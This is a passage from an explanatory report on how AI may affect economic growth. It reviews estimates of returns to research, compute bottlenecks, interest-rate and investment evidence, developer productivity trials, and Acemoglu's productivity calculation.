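| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The threshold of 1 is near the middle of the table, so published figures could support an answer on either side of it. The laboratories could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do. No public data exist on the last of these.

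Older kinds of software have longer records. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings of computing power, with 100 rating points worth about a halving, and estimated a return of 0.83. For other software they give 90 percent ranges:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
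| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 0.3 to 3.1 |

Only the range for logic puzzles is entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's model of automation, uses 1.25 from this work as its default value, with a wide margin of error.

### Ideas in the wider economy

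Estimates for the whole economy usually come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. Between 1948 and 2014, American total factor productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a return of 0.27. The paper's own estimate was 0.32, which is the source of the figure of about a third used in growth models.

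The most famous example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. By the 2010s, it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a regular pace. The number of transistors grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by only about 7 percent, so the return was about 5. People often cite this example as proof that research is becoming unproductive, but a field's return can still be far above the level needed for an explosion even as ideas get much harder to find.

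Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures for the whole economy and got a similar return, 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. That estimate assumes that research effort raises productivity. When they dropped the assumption, they found no statistically significant effect of research effort on productivity. The effect is hard to detect because research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

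There are plenty of other reasons to think that research drives technology. But this does mean that the figure of a third depends on which spending counts as research, a judgement that critics of Bloom and co-authors have disputed. They also point out that productivity is a residual. For China, estimates of annual productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 range from around zero to 3.6 percent, depending on how output is measured.

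### Can researchers replace computing power?

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. How much a chip shortage would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If firms responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The simplest version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58.

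Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing power got cheaper. When they measured computing power by the number of these experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

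The two estimates imply very different effects from adding researchers without adding computing power. If the two inputs start out equally important and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier study, assumed a σ of 1 for computing power and scientists in general.

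Both estimates of σ rest on little evidence. The sample has 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. By a later estimate, OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the first estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate both. The second depends especially heavily on the assumption because a constant ratio means, in effect, that every firm could run the same number of large experiments every year.

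Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two results. The first rests on better data, but the second seems closer to how AI research works, at least if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. The size of the training runs also mattered when they added it to the analysis. The data still fall well short of showing whether computing power will hold back automated research.

### When AI does the research

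All these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing before 2025. Better data from the same period would reduce the margins of error, but several things could change once AI takes over the research.

The number of researchers could rise much faster than it has before. Past growth rates come from periods when laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year, so they don't show what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold within a month. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once probably rose fast enough in the past not to matter, as laboratories found better tools for dividing and combining work.

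The old estimates still apply if the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen. A return above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though a return below 1 would still count against one.

AI systems doing research would also differ from human researchers in two ways that data on human laboratories don't reflect. Copies of one system can share code and results immediately, without years of training, which should make large teams easier to run. But they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

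Past improvements in algorithms may also have depended on growing computing power. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is the computing power used to train it. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 400. A researcher who looked only at a period when *A* and *T* grew together could easily credit the algorithms with gains that would stop as soon as the supply of chips did. It is also possible that researchers concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected more chips, and would have found different ones otherwise.

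Finally, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses separate elasticities for two kinds of AI progress, efficiency and capability. The capability elasticity is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks when technology improves by 1 percent. It cannot be estimated from records of human research, because that share hardly changed over the period they cover.

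Experiments could give better estimates than historical data. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

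## Evidence from bond yields and investment

Data from the years before AI did research are of little use for predicting how it will affect growth, but investors still have to form expectations. Their willingness to lend a government money for 30 years depends partly on how rich they expect people to be by then, and on whether they expect humanity to survive that long. Economists have therefore looked for beliefs about AI in bond prices and, more recently, in technology companies' spending on data centres.

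### Why riches and doom both raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them very rich or kill them. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. The Ramsey rule with extinction risk, r = ρ + δ + ηg, also predicts the interest rate in a simple market.

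If ρ is 1 percent, η is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Extinction risk also raises the real rate. If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies within a year, someone who borrows $10 for a year at zero interest repays only $5 on average, so borrowing looks attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

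In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put published forecasts of transformative AI into this kind of model. The yearly chance of its arrival starts at 2 percent and rises to 4 percent. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance of extinction and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent.

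Most of the increase comes from the chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years and makes a bond's payout worth little. These forecasts leave a 36.5 percent chance that it does not arrive by then. If a bond were worthless in every other case, the rate would rise by −ln(0.365)/30, or 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the model's 3.1. The probability of extinction has little effect, because an extra dollar is worth almost as little to someone extremely rich as to someone dead. Changing that probability from 0 to 100 percent raises the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

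| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent, so they concluded that investors gave very early dates little credence.

Rates have risen since. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That is 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022, about the increase in the table for a 20 percent chance by 2043. But AI is only one possible cause. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) consider three possible causes of a rise in estimates of the natural rate, the level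 at which short-term real rates eventually settle. These estimates have risen about 1 point since 2020. Halperin mostly credits monetary policy. He thinks interest rates rule out a high chance of something like 30 percent growth soon, but he also thinks even 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in them.

### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

To test the theory, Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds or by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and adjusted for the risk of default. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about 0.5 points on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. At that average ratio, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent would still add about 15 points to real rates.

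The direction of the effect is believable, but its size under explosive growth is a guess that extrapolates far beyond the data. The researchers dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in interest rate changes.

No comparable test exists for extinction, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. The best evidence comes from individuals whose expected lifespan changes. A new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, and people then saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

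### Why share prices are harder to read

Share prices may seem a more obvious place to look. But extinction would make shares worthless, governments might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be publicly traded. Faster growth can also lower share prices by raising interest rates. If dividends grow at the same rate *g* as consumption, and there is no risk, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is

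1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (η − 1)g).

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 9 times. With η at 1, growth has no effect on this ratio.

### Objections to using interest rates

Someone who expects extinction can bet on rising rates by selling bonds short, but the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before everyone dies. Chow and colleagues reply that borrowing to spend now benefits such a person even if other investors never change their minds. This is right in principle, but most people can't borrow much without collateral, and they pay higher interest than the government does. A few people who are certain of extinction may therefore have little effect on rates.

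Even a profitable bet may be difficult to hold for long enough. A commenter on the Chow and colleagues post wrote that the trading firm Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates. Another doubted that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they had none, prices could not reveal one. Chow and colleagues answer that too much money is at stake for investors to ignore. A 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of privately held American government debt by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion. That gives investors a strong reason to look for mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them early. Commenters also disagreed about whether the market reacted late to Covid-19. Share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some commenters had started preparing for the virus.

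Uncertainty creates a different problem, because people save more when they are unsure how rich they will be. If growth varies independently from year to year, Chow and colleagues subtract ½η² times its variance from the interest rate. If people are unsure about the long-run growth rate, the effect increases with the time horizon. Suppose AI raises expected growth by 1 point but adds uncertainty about the long-run growth rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. With η at 2, the 10-year interest rate rises by 1.2 points while the 30-year rate falls by 0.4. Low long-term interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect AI to have a large effect on growth but don't know whether it will raise or lower it.

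The economist Tyler Cowen raised a measurement problem in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023). AI might make tutoring and medical diagnosis very cheap while other prices barely change, and only some people would use the cheap services. Different people would face different inflation rates, and so different real interest rates. In a later post on the same blog, *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* (2024), Cowen expected the demand for investment in chips and other equipment to push real rates up.

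New and better products could also keep money valuable to people who are already rich. The writer Nicholas Decker argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that people might save more, not less, if a future dollar will buy much better things. A longer life is one example. One reply, in the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, is that new products have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar without stopping it. On that view, low rates are still evidence against transformative AI, but weaker evidence than they first seemed. The prospect of extinction would raise rates whatever new products people expected.

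### Bond yields when new models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how bond yields change around news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models.

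Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw AI progress as bringing explosive growth or extinction closer. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access.

Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether this could be due to chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how often changes in yields were equally large for those dates. They also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

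They used Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts, to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The table gives the probability of changes at least as extreme as those observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

| Test and window | All releases | AI date moved closer | AI date moved away |
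|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 4% | 0.7% | 98% |
| Random dates, 30 days either side | 13% | 4% | 74% |
| Shifted yields, 15 days either side | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Shifted yields, 30 days either side | 15% | 12% | 100% |

The decline is concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect faster progress. It remains after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. Dropping any three dates never reverses the decline, but sometimes makes it statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one, and 30 events is a small sample.

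Oddly, yields did not rise when the expected date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases in these cases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found an average decline of more than 0.12 points. It did not separate good news from bad, and suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects. The 2026 version gives much more weight to other explanations.

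### What a fall in yields could mean

In a simple model with η at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, since both make a bond worthless. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability.

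These totals are hard to believe. Investors could lower the yearly probability by 2.9 points only if they had started at 2.9 percent or higher, but the whole 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. A loss of 1.5 points would remove most of the ordinary growth in income per person. Long-term real rates also rose over the whole period, so other factors must have outweighed any effect of the releases.

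Andrews and Farboodi have another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes are the whole explanation. Ordinary government bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity. Extinction or unlimited wealth would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome should not change their relative price.

Yields might also fall because the people who buy safe bonds are not the people who will profit from AI. If workers who own few shares expect AI to hold down their wages, they will save more even as total output grows rapidly. In Caleb Maresca's model of this, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would make little difference because wealthy investors have the most influence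 on prices. That argument is less convincing if the wealthy hold mainly shares and other investors set bond prices.

Maresca had previously reached nearly the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assuming that each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Competition for that wealth could push one-year interest rates to 10 to 16 percent before then. Two reasonable assumptions about who will own AI therefore give predictions on opposite sides of today's rates.

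The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI could cause a savings glut. If AI raises the wealth of rich households, who save a larger share of their wealth than other households do, demand for safe investments rises and interest rates fall. This could happen even if everyone expects to consume more.

Government debt might also be getting safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, so good news about AI would make repayment more secure. However, the price of insurance against an American government default barely changed around the releases, and yields on corporate bonds fell too, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

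*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond manager PIMCO, estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds instead of a series of short-term ones. That half reflects stronger demand for long-term bonds rather than lower expected short-term rates, so it is consistent with investors wanting more safety.

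Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren extended the analysis and found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few owners and open models to spread them, which would fit the explanations based on inequality. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, the overall pattern remained but became less statistically significant, as one would expect if open models have the opposite effect.

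### What companies' spending implies

Investment points to much higher expectations. Wachter and Wachter collected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Equivalent share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

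They then ask how productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. In their model, the AI sector's output is z^(1−α)·K^α, where *K* is its capital, *z* its productivity and α capital's share of income. Companies invest until the expected return on one more unit of capital equals its cost:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = required return + depreciation.

If the right-hand side stays the same, *z* and *K* must rise by the same proportion. Yearly investment rises sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, but the capital stock rises by less because companies already own a lot of equipment. If 15 percent of that equipment wears out each year, for example, the stock ends up about 2.6 times as large. Wachter and Wachter's own calibration implies that productivity in the AI sector rises 2.7-fold.

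That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They also assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which gives a range of 5 to 58 points. They use share prices to estimate that the chance of a jump after 2030 is about 4 percent a year. A 4 percent chance of a 170 percent gain averages 6.8 percent a year, close to their figure of about 7 percent for expected long-run growth. But growth could vary enormously around this average, with a 36 percent chance of no jump at all in 25 years.

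The method assumes that companies judge their investments well. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of American GDP in the late 1990s, shortly before a wave of bankruptcies. Companies may also spend heavily because they fear losing customers to a rival, even if they expect the industry as a whole to earn little. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's estimate from contracts and other disclosures, because none of the five companies has published formal spending plans for that year.

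### Why spending and yields seem to disagree

Under the Ramsey rule with η at 1, real interest rates would be about 5 percentage points higher with steady growth of 7 percent than with steady growth of 2 percent. In Wachter and Wachter's model, rates rise by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points.

The difference arises because the growth comes in rare jumps. If a jump makes everyone 2.7 times as rich, then with a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth only 1/2.7³, or about a twentieth, as much as before. Investors therefore give little weight to this growth when deciding what to pay for a safe bond. Multiplying 6.8 percent by a twentieth gives about a third of a percentage point, not far from the model's half a point.

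This result depends on treating dislike of risk separately from dislike of uneven consumption over time. Chow and colleagues' main calculation uses one η for both. With their approach, a 4 percent yearly chance of the same jump would raise the interest rate by 4 × (1 − 2.7^(−η)), which is 2.5 points if η is 1 and 3.8 points if η is 3. The same beliefs about AI could therefore have a barely noticeable effect on rates or an obvious one, depending on the approach. Low rates are better evidence against a high risk of extinction, because that risk adds to the interest rate in full under both approaches.

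Companies also invest for their own profits, while bond yields depend partly on expected growth in the whole economy. A data centre can be a good investment if it takes revenue from other firms or replaces workers, even if the economy grows only a little faster. Halperin thinks AI companies could grow very quickly in a boom like that of the late 1990s without world economic growth coming anywhere near 30 percent. The executives who decide on this spending may also be more optimistic about AI than bond buyers are.

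### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares may reflect demand for insurance against AI as well as optimism about profits. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the economist Andrew Chen treats very rapid AI progress as a possible disaster for ordinary investors. If AI destroys the value of their work but enriches the companies that own the technology, shares in those companies pay the most when investors are most in need of money.

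Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI halves a household's consumption, and η is 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the household if that happens. An AI share pays $300 in that case and $100 otherwise, or $120 on average. Before any discounting for time, the share is worth 0.1 × 4 × 300 + 0.9 × 100 = $210 to the household. By the same calculation, a bond that always pays $120 is worth $156. The fear of AI raises the value of both assets, so share prices can rise while bond yields fall.

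This insurance works only if shareholders survive and can keep their profits. The study of model releases also gives little direct support to the idea, because neither the broad American share index nor the stock of Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI companies, showed a lasting unusual change around the releases.

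## Evidence from workplace experiments and AI use

Workplace experiments can measure AI's current effects, at least for the workers and tasks they cover, while bond prices and investment plans depend on what people expect AI to do.

### How a trial works

Comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't can be misleading, because the most capable people may adopt AI first and may save it for the tasks that suit it best. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning which workers use AI, or which tasks they use it for.

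In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised the tasks of 16 open-source developers. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects.

1. Each developer described the tasks they planned to do and forecast how much time AI would save.
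2. A random draw decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developers recorded how long each task took, and the researchers compared the two groups of tasks.

Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. If the researchers had instead randomly assigned each developer to work only one way, each group would have had about eight people, and one or two very fast ones could have skewed the result.

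Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task, and AI cut the time it took by about 21 percent. The estimate had a large margin of error, and they warned that it might not hold for other tools or later years. Both findings could be right, since METR's developers knew their projects very well and may have had less to gain from AI.

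### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

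METR (2026) considers the later results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60 percent on the other half. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 35 percent, but a developer who holds back the second half will show a saving of only 10 percent.

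METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and so found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, because developers held back some tasks, which makes AI look less useful than it is. But both later confidence intervals include zero, so the trial gives little idea of how large the gain is. METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that they couldn't hold back particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to join, because half would have to give up AI completely.

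Surveys are easier to run than experiments but less reliable. A separate survey in early 2026 found a median self-reported gain of threefold in speed and 1.4- to 2-fold in the value of work (METR 2026). In the 2025 trial, developers believed that tasks took 80 percent as long with AI when they took 119 percent as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would turn a reported threefold gain into a twofold one. It would also reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate whether AI progress is self-sustaining. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

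### Acemoglu's calculation

Even a perfect trial measures only the effect of one system on one set of tasks. It can't show what happens when every firm uses the system and prices and wages adjust, or when a better system replaces it.

To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists often use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If the cost of some tasks falls, total productivity rises by approximately the percentage saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. A 10 percent saving on tasks worth 5 percent of GDP therefore adds 0.5 percent. Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025:

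1. AI could do or speed up about 20 percent of the work in the American economy.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23 percent of that work. Acemoglu took this share from research on computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27 percent. This is the average from two early studies, in which AI saved 40 percent of the time on professional writing and raised the output of customer support staff by 14 percent.
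4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent.
5. Productivity rises by 4.6 percent × 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

That is less than 0.07 percent a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for the GDP increase as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

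### The same sum with newer figures

Korinek and colleagues use almost the same formula in their scenarios. They multiply labour's 60 percent share of income by the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the cost saving. The table compares their figures with Acemoglu's.

| | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | Cost saving | Gain in productivity |
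|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 26–36% | 0.25–0.38% |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.2% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which give large savings extra weight. A 55 percent saving counts as 0.80 and a 26 percent saving as 0.30.)

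On these figures, AI had by mid-2026 delivered between two-fifths and three-fifths of the ten-year gain that Acemoglu forecast. In the modest scenario, the gain reaches his total by 2030.

The extreme scenario gives 20 times the gain of the modest one because each factor is between 2.5 and 3 times as large and the factors are multiplied together. But compared with mid-2026, the amount of use has the most room to grow. Raising it from 10 to 60 percent would multiply the gain by six, while moving to the extreme scenario's share of tasks would multiply it by 3.6 and to its cost saving by at most 2.7.

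AI use is also hard to measure. Census surveys from late 2025 found that 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work. If the true figure were 20 percent, the gain so far would be 0.5 to 0.8 percent, which might already reach Acemoglu's ten-year total.

Hulten's rule is accurate only for small changes. When savings are large, bottlenecks in other tasks limit output, so the 14 percent is very approximate.

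### What the calculation leaves out

Most critics accept Acemoglu's arithmetic but object to what he leaves out. The online essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the ways AI could raise productivity, including those he sets aside.

AI might create new kinds of work for people. Acemoglu's own research with Pascual Restrepo found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. He defends leaving new tasks out of his forecast by arguing that nobody can yet name the ones generative AI will bring: "I don't think we know those yet, and that's what the issue is." He also argues that some new uses, such as manipulative advertising, could raise measured output while making people worse off. These are fair reasons to leave new tasks out of a forecast, but not to treat the result as an upper limit.

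Faster research is another omission, though it may not matter much over ten years. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits build up slowly. They call this estimate a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

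The most serious problem is that the calculation fixes AI's abilities at roughly their 2023 level. Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent could be too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones. Later evidence points the other way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, about twice the scores of its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

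A rise like this can make an unprofitable tool profitable. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, the AI costs almost nothing and checking its work costs $50. At a 2.5 percent success rate, trying AI first and hiring the professional if it fails costs about $538 on average, more than hiring the professional straight away. At 41.3 percent it costs about $344, a saving of 31 percent. The index provides little evidence about work that depends on colleagues, changing instructions or knowledge of a particular firm, and it excludes physical work.

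Acemoglu may have become less confident that the effects will be small. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), he was one of more than 200 people who signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for research and guardrails before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Signing the letter is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in his estimate of 0.66 percent, though it doesn't amount to revising that estimate.

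### How people and firms use AI

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on conversations with Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task, but the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations. By February, use had spread over a wider range of tasks, according to the *Economic Index March 2026 report*. In just over half of chats, people worked through the task with Claude or learned from it. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly have it do the whole task.

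The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* finds that a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of messages, while a typical session in Claude Code, the company's tool for longer tasks, takes a single instruction. In the report's survey of about 9,700 users, 86 percent said AI made them faster, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. The respondents are far from typical, since about 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

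Usage data can show which tasks people use AI for, but not whether their firms produce more. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their firms. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. One reason may be light use, since the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours would gain less than 4 percent from that even if AI doubled their speed while they used it.

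The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, about twice what Acemoglu predicted for ten years. They may have been thinking of output per worker, though, which is a different measure from his. They also expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. These forecasts are guesses, and executives may have trouble noticing a 1 percent effect among a firm's other changes.

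### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records don't depend on people's impressions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Total employment at these firms grew by 6 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. It grew by 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

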